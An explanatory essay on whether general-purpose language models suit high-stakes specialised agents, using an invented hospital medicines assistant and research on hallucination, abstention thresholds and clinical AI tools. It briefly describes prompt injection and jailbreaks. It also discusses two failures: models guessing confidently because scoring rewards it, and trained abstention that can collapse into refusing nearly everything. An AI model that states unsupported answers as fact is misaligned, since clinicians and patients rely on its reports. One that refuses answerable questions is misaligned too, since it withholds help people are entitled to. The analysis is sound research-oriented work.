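# Are general-purpose language models suitable bases for high-stakes specialised agents?

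## Specialised agents built on general-purpose models, and the argument against them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or piece of a word, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained for many kinds of task rather than one field. Companies and hospitals turn them into specialised agents, products for one field such as medicine, law or finance. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI connected ChatGPT to the patient-record system Epic and to nine official data sources, including the drug-label database DailyMed, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches Epic integration with ChatGPT for Healthcare*.

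Critics argue that general-purpose models are a poor basis for agents that answer high-stakes questions, where acting on a wrong answer can cause serious or irreversible harm. They point to three weaknesses. The first is hallucination, in which the model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. The second is manipulability, or how easily the person in the conversation can move the model away from the evidence or its operator's rules. The third is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the model should treat only as data, such as an email or a patient's file.

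Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business Azure, and three Microsoft colleagues made a large part of this argument in ACM Queue in 2024. They described hallucination, prompt injection and "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's rules) as fundamental to how language models work, and as a serious challenge in healthcare, finance and law. They saw no simple fix, but concluded that the challenge can be overcome, because the model is only one part of the system people use.

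### How a general model becomes a specialised agent

Developers train a language model in stages. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a Leiden University textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), describes pretraining as the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a huge collection of text. This can take months for a large commercial model. In post-training, developers use example conversations and human preferences to train the model to follow instructions and give acceptable answers.

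The textbook reserves the term "base model" for the raw result of pretraining, which is generally not yet fit for practical use. Here it means, more broadly, the model underneath a specialised agent, whether or not the model's developer has already trained it to converse. A hospital that adds its own guidelines to the model behind ChatGPT has a base model only in this wider sense. The wider sense fits the question better because the hospital inherits the effects of post-training, good or bad.

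Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the ordinary computer code that assembles the prompt, processes the answer, calls outside tools and keeps track of the task. Most of what makes an agent specialised is in that code. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes one case in unusual detail. Doctors, nurses and students at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, can put questions to an assistant inside the patient record. The assistant runs on Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model that anyone can download.

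The cheapest way to specialise a model is with instructions, text that the builder places before every question to set the task and its limits. With retrieval, the software also fetches documents for the model to base its answer on. At Saint-Luc the prompt always contains the date, the staff member's role and the patient's allergies, chronic conditions and medications, each with the date it was recorded. The software then adds as many as 20 clinical documents from the patient's file, stopping at 50,000 characters. It can also add the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation notes and imaging reports from a regional network.

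Tools let the model trigger an operation in other software. When a question at Saint-Luc calls for medical literature, the model writes a search query, a search engine runs it over a selected part of the PubMed database, and a further call to the model picks three documents from the results. Tools can also place an order or send a message, which makes mistakes more serious. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, observe that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, while an agent may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse.

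Fine-tuning, unlike these methods, changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, which typically takes minutes to hours. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, an evaluation at Lausanne University Hospital, names fine-tuning on medical data as one of two main strategies for using open models in health care. Griot and colleagues at Saint-Luc put off fine-tuning and list it among their next steps.

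Safeguards are checks or limits outside the base model, such as a filter, a permission rule or a human reviewer. The Saint-Luc assistant can retrieve only what the user already has permission to see, and every answer comes with a list of the sources the software consulted. A small group of physicians gets each new version of the model first, and its release to everyone else depends on their feedback.

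The builder therefore controls the instructions, the documents, the tools and the safeguards, but has only partial control over the model itself. No hospital in this position chose the pretraining text or the training method. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can freeze a version and test any replacement, as Saint-Luc does with medical exam questions and tasks of its own. A builder that rents a model over the internet has less control. In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* (2023), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes only the initial of the surname, warned that the model behind an API might change and break prompts that used to work.

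Running a model in-house can be expensive and can limit which models a hospital can use. Saint-Luc bought a $400,000 server, though its team estimates that hardware for a smaller model would cost under $50,000. In Lausanne, patient data rules prevented the hospital from using outside services, and its computing capacity helped restrict the evaluation to open models of 1 to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about a tenth of the size of Saint-Luc's or less. The best base model may therefore not be among those a hospital can consider.

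### Suitability depends on the task

Suitability, as used here, depends on the model, the amount of error the task tolerates, the system around the model, and the available alternatives. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post on planted instructions, David C likewise judges the use rather than the model alone. The post concludes that if a system's security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs".

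How much error a task can tolerate depends heavily on whether someone checks the answer before acting on it. If a pharmacist asks which painkillers interact with a patient's blood thinner, and reads the drug label the agent cites before advising anyone, a wrong answer wastes a few minutes. If a nurse asks for a dose in an emergency and injects what the screen shows, the same mistake by the same model reaches the patient unchecked.

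American regulators rely on the same contrast. Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, on four conditions that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Software that warns of drug interactions based on current labelling can qualify. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. The FDA adds that urgency worsens automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestions, which leads people to follow bad advice and to miss what the machine failed to flag. The guidance is non-binding and gives no acceptable error rate, but it does establish that a clinician's presence counts as a check only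 if the clinician has the time and information needed to disagree.

Checking an AI tool's output takes up time that hospitals hope to save. According to Lianhe Zaobao's newspaper report *医院用AI简化药务流程 药剂师可专注高值照护*, pharmacists at Singapore's National University Health System spend more than 350 hours a week reconciling medicines at admission and discharge, and about 310 more verifying orders for inpatients. The group introduced an AI platform to reduce this work, but the platform's output is for reference only and a pharmacist makes the final judgement. More thorough checking reduces the time saved, so wherever such a tool succeeds, there will be some pressure to check less thoroughly.

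The field an agent works in does not determine how much error is tolerable either. Syed and colleagues sort uses into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure. They place healthcare and legal systems in the most critical tier, and information retrieval and drafts that a person reviews in the lowest. A hospital agent that looks up facts about medicines for a pharmacist to verify seems to belong in both, and which tier applies depends on whether the pharmacist actually verifies them.

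### A hospital agent as a worked example

The running example is an invented hospital whose agent answers staff questions about medicines. The agent reads patient notes and guidelines, and receives 100,000 questions a year, of which it can answer 90% correctly. The hospital will tolerate one wrong answer released per 10,000 questions, where "released" means that it reaches the person who asked. These figures are illustrative, not measurements or recommended standards.

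The volume is somewhat high but plausible. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, users at Saint-Luc sent their assistant 20,225 messages on all subjects, a rate of about 46,000 a year, and use was still growing.

At 90%, there are 10,000 questions a year that the agent cannot answer correctly. The tolerance allows ten wrong answers a year. Write *e* for the share of questions on which the model would produce a wrong answer if it always answered, and *c* for the share of those wrong answers that something stops before release, whether the model declines to answer or a safeguard catches the mistake. The rate of wrong answers released is then

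*e* × (1 − *c*)

With *e* at 0.10 and a limit of 0.0001, *c* must be at least 0.999, so the agent may let through at most one of every 1,000 wrong answers it would otherwise give. An agent that refused every question would also meet the limit but would be useless, so the hospital also needs most of the 90,000 good answers to get through.

Evidence from real products gives little idea of how far off such a target is. In the evaluation that OpenAI published with its Epic connection, physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe, over 4,363 ratings, and 93% "good" or better for accuracy. The remaining 0.9% is equivalent to 90 per 10,000, but it can't be compared directly with the rate of wrong answers in the example, because a response can be unsafe without being false, and vice versa. The sample is also too small, since at one wrong answer per 10,000, a set of 4,363 would contain fewer than one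 on average. Ratings from routine use are even less informative. Once the assistant was in general service at Saint-Luc, staff rated under 1% of its answers, 90 of them favourably and 100 unfavourably, and Griot and colleagues say that such ratings are not enough for monitoring on their own. A relevant complaint came from a physician in the earlier pilot, who reported that the assistant seemed to confuse preventive with therapeutic anticoagulation, which call for different doses.

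### The argument in four premises

The case against general-purpose models is often put loosely, as a list of embarrassing failures. To yield the conclusion that a given model is an unsuitable base for a given high-stakes task, it needs all of the following:

1. At some rate, the model errs, yields to pressure or obeys instructions that an attacker has planted.
2. That rate exceeds what the task tolerates.
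3. Neither training nor safeguards can bring the rate low enough.
4. A better base model is available, or the organisation would do better with no agent at all.

If any one of these premises fails, the conclusion no longer follows, though the model might still be unsuitable for another reason, such as cost or privacy. The broader claim, that general-purpose models are unsuitable for all high-stakes agents, requires much more. The premises about tolerance, remedies and alternatives would have to hold for every such task, and a single task where one of them fails is a counterexample.

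Hardly anyone disputes that models fail at some rate. An ACM Queue article gives the example of a model that recalls a fact with 99% probability. But pharmacists also make mistakes and can be deceived. The same article points out that organisations have long built dependable processes out of fallible staff, through training, vetting, monitoring and having people check one another's work. A failure rate above zero therefore doesn't show that a model is unsuitable unless it exceeds what the task can tolerate.

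In the hospital example, the agent would be wrong on 10% of questions, and the limit is 0.01%. Whether this rules the agent out may depend on its task. If it only drafted answers, and a pharmacist rewrote each one from the source documents before anyone else saw it, the hospital could tolerate many bad drafts, because the errors would take up the pharmacist's time rather than harm patients.

Most of the real disagreement is about remedies, and the argument often confuses the claim that nobody can eliminate a flaw with the claim that nobody can make it rare enough. The ACM Queue article asserts the first and rejects the second. It calls the weaknesses inherent in the present generation of models, and says hallucination and jailbreaks are probably inherent in all language models, but it recommends layers of defence on the assumption that each will sometimes fail. David C likewise doubts that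 anyone will ever fully remove the risk of planted instructions, and advises using ordinary, non-AI rules to limit what the system can do. The 2023 post had already urged organisations to design systems whose worst case they could accept. Eliminating a flaw would be necessary only if no failures could be tolerated. The imaginary hospital tolerates ten wrong answers a year, so a system that released five would pass even though the model still had its flaws.

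None of this shows that a system can reach the 99.9% the hospital needs. Someone has to demonstrate that, including under deliberate attack. Attackers look for the inputs that fail, so a rate measured on ordinary questions may overstate how well the system performs.

The claim about alternatives gets the least attention and probably deserves more. Vendors of specialised products make it routinely. When the Southern Philippines Medical Center adopted UpToDate Expert AI, which answers from expert-written medical articles and links to them, a representative of the seller contrasted it with general-purpose tools, saying that in health care "you cannot afford an answer that is simply made up". Lianhe Zaobao's pharmacists would presumably agree. But the seller has an interest in the comparison, and SunStar's *SPMC makes history as first Mindanao gov't hospital to adopt clinical AI* reports that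 the product itself combines generative AI with the curated articles. The example is therefore better evidence for using good sources than against using general-purpose models.

The other alternative is to have no agent, and how well that works varies from place to place. The Philippine hospital was running at an estimated 133% of capacity. Suppose that staff in such a hospital, hurried and working from memory, would get three medicine questions in 10,000 wrong, and that an agent would release two wrong answers in 10,000. The agent would miss the example's target, but withdrawing it would leave patients worse off. Rejecting any agent that misses its target, regardless of what replaces it, is a coherent position where the target is a legal requirement or the question can wait for a specialist. It is hard to defend where someone will answer the question tonight anyway, because it ignores how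 well they would do it.

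## Hallucination and the ability to decline to answer

"Hallucination" can refer to several kinds of mistake, and the kinds a hospital counts affect both the rate it measures and the remedy it chooses. A model can make a false claim about the world, such as giving the wrong maximum dose. It can make a claim that the supplied documents do not support. It can also reason badly from correct facts, for instance by multiplying incorrectly when it converts a dose per kilogram into a dose for one patient.

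Researchers classify hallucinations differently. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) follows an established division between factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable knowledge, and faithfulness errors, which concern the supplied context or instructions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) calls a hallucination "intrinsic" if it contradicts the user's prompt and "extrinsic" if it contradicts the training data or outside reality. One of its intrinsic examples is a counting error. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The paper notes that models receive text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and counted correctly.

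Under the definition used here, a false conclusion presented as fact is a hallucination, whatever caused it. Reasoning errors are still worth recording separately, because a calculator or longer reasoning can fix them but can't supply a fact the model never learned.

Some cases are hard to place because truth and support can come apart:

| What the hospital's agent does | Is the medical claim true? | Do the supplied documents support it? |
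|---|---|---|
| Cites a real guideline for a correct dose that the guideline never mentions | Yes | No |
| Repeats a dose from a guideline that a newer edition has replaced | No | Yes |
| Adds a correct drug interaction from its training, with no citation | Yes | No |
| Reports no allergies when the file lists penicillin | No | No |

The easiest error to miss is a real citation that doesn't support the point. The guideline exists and the dose is right, so checking either one alone reveals no error, but the agent's claim that the guideline supports the dose is false. That counts as a hallucination here, and it does practical harm because a pharmacist who trusts the citation has no reason to look further. The wrong dose from the outdated guideline is also a hallucination, but a better base model wouldn't prevent it because the fault is in the hospital's document collection. Acting on the uncited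 interaction would do no harm, but including it breaks the rules of a system that promises to answer only from its sources.

Most of the research below scores short factual answers as right or wrong. This measures false claims about the world, but not how often an agent misuses a real source.

### Why pretraining leads to false statements

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why a model would state falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech published a preprint in September 2025 and the peer-reviewed version in Nature in April 2026.

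The argument begins with a set of plausible statements, divided into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. The authors then define a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples are valid statements from the training distribution, the other half are errors picked at random, and the task is to label each one. Any language model can serve as the labeller. One reads off the probability that the model assigns to a statement, labels the statement valid if that probability is above 1/|*E*| (one divided by the number of possible errors), and labels it an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

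error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. The fraction |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output above the 1/|*E*| cut-off and the share of the training text above it.

The factor of two follows from considering each kind of labelling mistake. If an error is labelled valid, the model must have assigned it a probability above the cut-off of 1/|*E*|. The same error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the labelling task, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. If valid statements are labelled as errors, they lie below the cut-off, where a calibrated model has to place about as much total probability as the training text does. Valid statements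 below the cut-off can account for only a little of that probability, so the rest must fall on errors.

A person's birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects names to dates. A model that has never seen a particular birthday can't tell the right claim from the wrong ones, which pushes the misclassification rate towards one half and the error rate towards 100%. DeepSeek-V3 was instructed to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, but gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

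How often a model hallucinates depends on how many facts its training text barely covers. Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next observation will be something new as the share of past observations that have turned up exactly once. Kalai and colleagues use this estimate to show that, for facts without any pattern, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

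The full bound subtracts *δ* and two corrections, one for the number of wrong options and one for the amount of data. With 364 wrong options, the corrections lower the 20% to about 18% for 100 million training examples and to about 8% for one million, so the simple version holds only for very large collections. There is also a proof that a calibrated algorithm exists with an error rate close to the bound, so in this idealised setting the share of one-off facts is a fair estimate of the error rate as well as a minimum.

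For the hospital, this implies that a model working from memory should do well on the standard dose of a common painkiller, which appears in thousands of documents, and badly on an interaction described in a single case report. But the theory doesn't explain why models have been prone to inventing academic references, which usually appear in many places rather than just one. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

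The bound also applies only to models that are calibrated in this sense. Pretraining tends to produce such models, because training would continue if scaling all the above-cut-off probabilities up or down could improve the fit to the training text. Post-training can make calibration worse. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reproduced in the preprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred outputs) and worse calibration after it. The model underlying a hospital's agent has nearly always been through that stage, so the theorem alone can't determine its hallucination rate.

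### Why models go on guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of marking tests discourages this. If a correct answer gets one point and everything else gets zero, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score (0.01) than declining to answer (zero). Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one, WildBench, gave any credit for declining.

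The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it is less certain that it explains the behaviour of commercial models. Terven and colleagues provide some direct evidence on training rewards from an early phase of their work, in which they trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, under two schemes. One gave no reward for either a wrong answer or an abstention, and the other penalised wrong answers. On a test that penalised errors, the model trained with the penalty scored 0.17 points per question higher on one set of trivia questions and 0.31 higher on another. This supports the claim that rewards affect guessing, but the claim that leaderboards lead companies to choose the wrong rewards is still an inference from incentives.

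The 2026 article reports a test of a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model was asked every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. On 4,326 factual questions, this reduced errors for every model, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A company that advertised accuracy would therefore have had an incentive to leave the remedy out.

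### When an answer is worth the risk

The authors propose that tests should penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

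The denominator is positive, so the expected score is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

With *t* at 0.9 the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points, and one wrong answer wipes out nine right ones. At 95% confidence an answer has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it is worth giving. At 90% the expected score is exactly zero. At 80% it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and the model does better to decline. Ordinary marking is the special case where *t* is zero. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

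A threshold of 0.9 would not protect the example hospital. A perfectly calibrated model could have 91% confidence in every answer, follow the rule, and be wrong 9% of the time. To guarantee no more than one wrong answer in 10,000 from the threshold alone, the hospital would need *t* = 0.9999, which corresponds to a penalty of 9,999. A lower threshold could be enough if the model's confidence in most answers were far above it, but the hospital would have to measure that.

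The rule also relies on the model having a good estimate of its own chances and acting on it.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual recall and abstention from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including health and law. The model being tested gets no documents or tools. It is told that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

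The "hallucination rate" is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of those it didn't answer correctly. It excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false.

Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions and never give partial answers. The first gets 68 right, gets 16 wrong and declines 16, so its hallucination rate is 50% (16 of the 32 questions it didn't get right). The second gets 20 right, gets 16 wrong and declines 64, so its rate is 20% (16 of 80). The second looks much safer by this measure, but both gave 16 wrong answers, which made up 44% of the answers the second gave and only 19% of those the first gave.

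Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in late October 2026 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort. The results page for the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), lists the three lowest rates as 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

The example hospital has 10,000 questions a year that its agent cannot answer correctly, which is the group the hallucination rate describes. If the rates carried over unchanged, the results would be:

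| Base model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers a year | Multiple of the hospital's limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 5,900 | 590 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 5,000 | 500 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 1,100 | 110 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 400 | 40 |

The choice of base model changes the result almost fifteenfold, from 5,900 to 400, but even the best model here would exceed the limit by a factor of forty. To meet the limit through abstention alone, the agent would need a hallucination rate of 0.1%.

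These numbers are only a rough guide to how an agent would perform in a real hospital. The test uses questions selected for difficulty and provides no documents, whereas the hospital agent reads guidelines and patient notes. Products that work from sources have their own error rates, which must be measured separately. The grading may also be too lenient for medicine. Jackson and colleagues count "25" as partially correct when the right answer is 24.8, and they don't count partially correct answers as hallucinations, but a pharmacist might not accept that difference in a dose.

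The hallucination rate also doesn't show how many questions a cautious model declines that it could have answered correctly. The net score, reported on the same page, helps to show this. It is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Carbon has a net score of 54 and Opus 5.5 has 48. Together with their hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus 5.5 got about 65% right and 17% wrong. If each wrong answer lost 9 points, Carbon would still score a little under 20 points per 100 questions more than a model that declined everything, while Opus 5.5 would score about 90 points less than that model. Neither model was told of such a penalty, and either might have answered fewer questions if it had been.

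Models have improved greatly on this kind of test. When the test launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 4.8. GPT-5 at high effort had a hallucination rate of 81%. The large differences between current models also suggest that developers have considerable control over how often a model guesses.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

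A hospital could make a model more cautious by writing a strict confidence threshold into its instructions, but only if the model adjusted to it. In a 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so, using thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. All four declined more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At 0.75 and 0.9, they all scored below zero, which is what they would have scored by declining all 4,326 questions.

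Kumaran and colleagues, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), separated the effect of the instructed confidence threshold from that of the model's own confidence. Both influenced whether the model declined, but confidence had too much weight. A 1% rise in confidence offset a rise of about 1.49% in the threshold, whereas a perfectly calibrated model that followed the instruction would weight the two equally.

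Smaller models do worse. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But the threshold had almost no effect with that line in place, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

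Abstention had little room to rise above 91%, so Moon also looked at the results without the extra line, where the stricter threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. One version treated up to 40% of the questions inconsistently, for example by declining at a loose threshold and answering at a stricter one. In a further test, Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they didn't have to estimate it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

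Moon's results cover short trivia questions and open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest commercial models. They matter to hospitals that can only run small models of their own, as in Lausanne. If such a model declines often when a hospital tests it with an abstention instruction, the hospital could easily be wrong to conclude that the model is weighing the risk.

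### Training models to decline

Another approach is to train the model to abstain. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on questions from medical entrance exams. They gave 1 point for a correct answer, deducted 1 point for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know". When that reward is 0.3, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 65% confident.

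Under this scheme, Qwen-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, gave wrong answers to 10.3% of questions, down from 32.5%. Its correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%, and it declined 41% of the questions. If the hospital's agent changed in the same proportions, it would still give about 3,200 wrong answers a year and would lose about 26,000 of its 90,000 correct ones. The test set had only around 100 questions, so each percentage could easily be off by several points.

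Under the same reward, however, the smaller Granite-3.3-2B learned to answer "I don't know" to everything. It declined 7% of questions at a reward of −0.25 and 78% at zero, which left only a narrow range of rewards between hardly any effect and near-total refusal. On open-ended mathematics problems, by contrast, Granite almost never declined before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward, and it ended up declining none. It learned to abstain on these problems only after Jha and colleagues first showed it examples.

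Terven and colleagues identify a related problem in their own method, which scores each response against the average of its group. If every response in the group attempts an answer, a higher penalty for answering lowers all their scores equally. The comparison with the average cancels the penalty out, so the model gets no signal that it should have been more careful.

The study compared this kind of training with leaving the model unchanged and training a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. On 2,000 trivia questions, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, a filter based on Qwen3-14B's own calibrated confidence released answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The learned selector released answers to more questions (30.9%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5%). Changes to the model's own training brought no consistent gains. The automatic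 marking rejected some valid answers, but a partial review by hand left the selector's advantage almost unchanged.

The selector did much worse on questions from another dataset. It released answers to 9.5% of them, and 43% of those answers were wrong, so it scored lower than it would have by declining every question. Moon found the same weakness in a filter that applied the threshold outside the model. When Moon calibrated the filter on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, it also scored lower than declining every question at a threshold of 0.75. A hospital would therefore have to calibrate a filter on its own questions, and probably check it again whenever those questions changed.

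A small change to the prompt can also undo trained caution. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow thresholds, and at a threshold of 0.75 it answered 1% of questions. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to at least 93%. A hospital that added a similar instruction to give busy clinicians shorter replies could unintentionally stop the model from abstaining.

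There are signs that models contain more information about whether they should answer than their replies reflect. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model produced the first word of its reply, they compared its strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to abstain. This measure distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, but on average the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Parts of the network that favour answering acted early, and parts that favour declining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the outcome. A small program that read these internal signals chose correctly between answering and declining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did. Such a program needs access to the model's internal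 workings, so a hospital could use it only with a model the hospital runs itself.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Russinovich and his colleagues at Microsoft thought hallucination was probably inherent in all language models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, rejects the idea that it is inevitable, arguing that models "can abstain when uncertain". The assumptions behind the proofs explain much of this disagreement.

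The theorem of Kalai and colleagues assumes calibration. A model that never makes an error is possible, but its miscalibration, *δ*, must then be large, so its output can't match the training text in the way pretraining aims for. This matters little for a hospital agent, which doesn't need to reproduce the statistics of internet text.

Kalai and colleagues cite proofs by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model can therefore avoid invalid statements by keeping to a narrow part of that range. Similarly, arguments from computational difficulty show that errors are unavoidable only when a model has to answer. A model cannot decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key,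 but it can avoid making a false statement by replying "I don't know" where that is a valid reply.

Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate. It has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and it replies "I don't know" to anything else. This refutes the claim that every language model must hallucinate, but the system is a poor template for a product, because a general-purpose model is valuable almost entirely for answering questions nobody wrote down in advance. The example also depends on the database being correct. Abstention protects only against errors the system is unsure about, so it doesn't help when a model has learned a false dose from many sources that state it confidently.

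Retrieval doesn't remove the need to abstain either. A search can fail to find the answer, and training under ordinary marking still encourages the model to guess when that happens.

Models that escape the proofs by declining to answer give fewer useful answers, and the AA-Omniscience results give some idea of how many are lost. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but isn't among the three highest net scores, so its net score can be no higher than 46. It therefore answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly, compared with roughly 65% for Claude Opus 5.5. Some of the gap may come from questions Argon would have got wrong anyway rather than from correct answers it withheld, and the published scores don't separate the two. A hospital could do so by running a candidate model twice on the hospital's own questions, with and without permission to decline, and counting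 how many correct answers are lost when declining is allowed.

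## Whether specialised tools make fewer errors than general models

People who argue that general-purpose models are too error-prone for settings such as hospitals assume that a better base exists, and they usually point to specialised tools. That term can mean either a base model fine-tuned on medical or legal text or a product built around an unmodified model.

A hospital has a reason to change its base model if a medically trained model makes fewer errors than a general-purpose one. But when a specialised product makes fewer errors than a general-purpose model on its own, the product's documents and checks may explain the difference, and its base model may well be general-purpose too. Buyers often can't find out which base model a product uses. The makers of OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two widely used clinical products, do not disclose their base models or how they trained them,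 according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

### Models trained on medical text

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compared seven general-purpose models with four medical ones. The median general-purpose model gave hallucination-free answers 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the median medical model. If the two groups were alike, a gap this large would occur by chance about 1.2% of the time.

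The medical and general-purpose models also differed in age and size, so this result doesn't show that medical training makes a model worse. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, the general-purpose models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, all only a few months old. The medical models included Meditron and Med-Alpaca, both from 2023. Meditron has at most 70 billion parameters and Med-Alpaca at most 13 billion, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. Kim and colleagues observed that the newer models resisted hallucination well from the start, but that older ones, including the medical models, often didn't. Their later version also covers MedGemma, a medical model that Google released in 2025. It too fell short of the general-purpose median, but its largest version has only 27 billion parameters.

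Isolating the effect of medical training would require comparing a model with a further-trained copy of itself. But the cause of the errors hardly mattered to a hospital choosing a base model in early 2025, because the medical models it could download were older and smaller and made more errors. The result is less useful to a hospital like Lausanne's, which can run only small models and must choose between a general-purpose one and a medical one. Further training can also weaken a model's safety behaviour.

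### Two studies of OpenEvidence that disagree

OpenEvidence answers physicians' clinical questions with references to the medical literature. The company estimates that 40% of American physicians use it, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), a news article in the Journal of Medical Internet Research. UpToDate Expert AI, which the Southern Philippines Medical Center adopted, is a similar tool.

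*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh et al., 2025) reported that general-purpose models beat both clinical tools. Nature Medicine published a revised version, with newer models and an additional test, on June 12, 2026. Within weeks, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel et al., 2026) reported that OpenEvidence beat the general-purpose models.

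| | Vishwanath and colleagues, revised version | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Specialised products | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| Real questions | 100, from clinicians using a GPT service at NYU Langone | 620, from physicians using OpenEvidence |
| Public test questions | 500 from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench | 187 from HealthBench |
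| Physicians judging | 12 | 149 |
| What the physicians did | Scored each answer from 1 to 4 | Chose between two answers |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Browser | API |
| Web search for general-purpose models | On | On |
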